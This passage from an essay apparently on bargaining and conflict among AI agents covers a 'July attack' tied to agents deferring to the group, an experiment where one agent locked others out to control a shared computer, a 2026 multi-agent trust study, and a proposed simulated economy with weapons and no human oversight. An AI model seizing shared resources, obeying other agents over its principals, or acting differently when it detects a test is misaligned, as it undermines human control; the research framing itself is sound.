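Training can also make agents more cooperative. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach objectives together. This partly answers Trivedi and colleagues' complaint that developers train AIs as if nobody else existed. But Anderson notes that OpenAI believes training models to work under other agents helped cause the July attack, because it made them more willing to defer to the group. An AI that readily gives up its own task for the group's is easy to cooperate with, but it is not really bargaining for its own goals.

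None of the agents in these experiments could make itself more capable, so the three copies in the software conflict were as able at the end as at the start. The closest an agent came to pulling ahead was locking the others out, which gave it control of the shared computer. Some Mythos agents handed that control back, but they had much less to lose (a programming language) than an agent that could control most of the world's resources.

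### A closer experiment

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) tests a situation more like a society. Five agents with different objectives negotiate over five issues with four options each, giving 1,024 possible packages. A deal needs four of the five votes, so four agents can agree at the expense of the fifth, which can't happen with only two agents. After each game, the agents assess how far they can trust each other. One established method for turning their feedback into a trust score reliably identified a hostile agent in every condition. The paper's subtitle mentions a "trust-agreement gap", which matches the earlier distinction between enforcement and bargaining.

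An experiment closer to the question would use models whose goals differ because of their training, not their prompts. Ideally the models would come from different developers, so that they didn't share habits or values. Researchers would put them in a closed, simulated economy with equal resources, which each could spend on its goal, on weapons or on growing faster. The agents could sign binding contracts, read each other's programs or hand everything to a jointly built successor. They would have no human to appeal to.

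The researchers could then test the theory by changing one condition at a time. With the war losses in the earlier example of A and B, Powell's condition predicts that a patient B will attack if A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to 90 percent, but not if it will rise only to 60 percent. Agents that kept the peace in both cases would probably have a reason for restraint that the theory omits, while agents that fought in both would have failed to make an available deal in the second case. Mergers allow a similar test, because the theory also predicts which weights each founder should refuse.

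To find out whether capability itself makes a difference, the researchers would have to repeat the experiments with stronger and weaker models given the same kind of training. They would also need to check whether the agents could tell that the economy was simulated.
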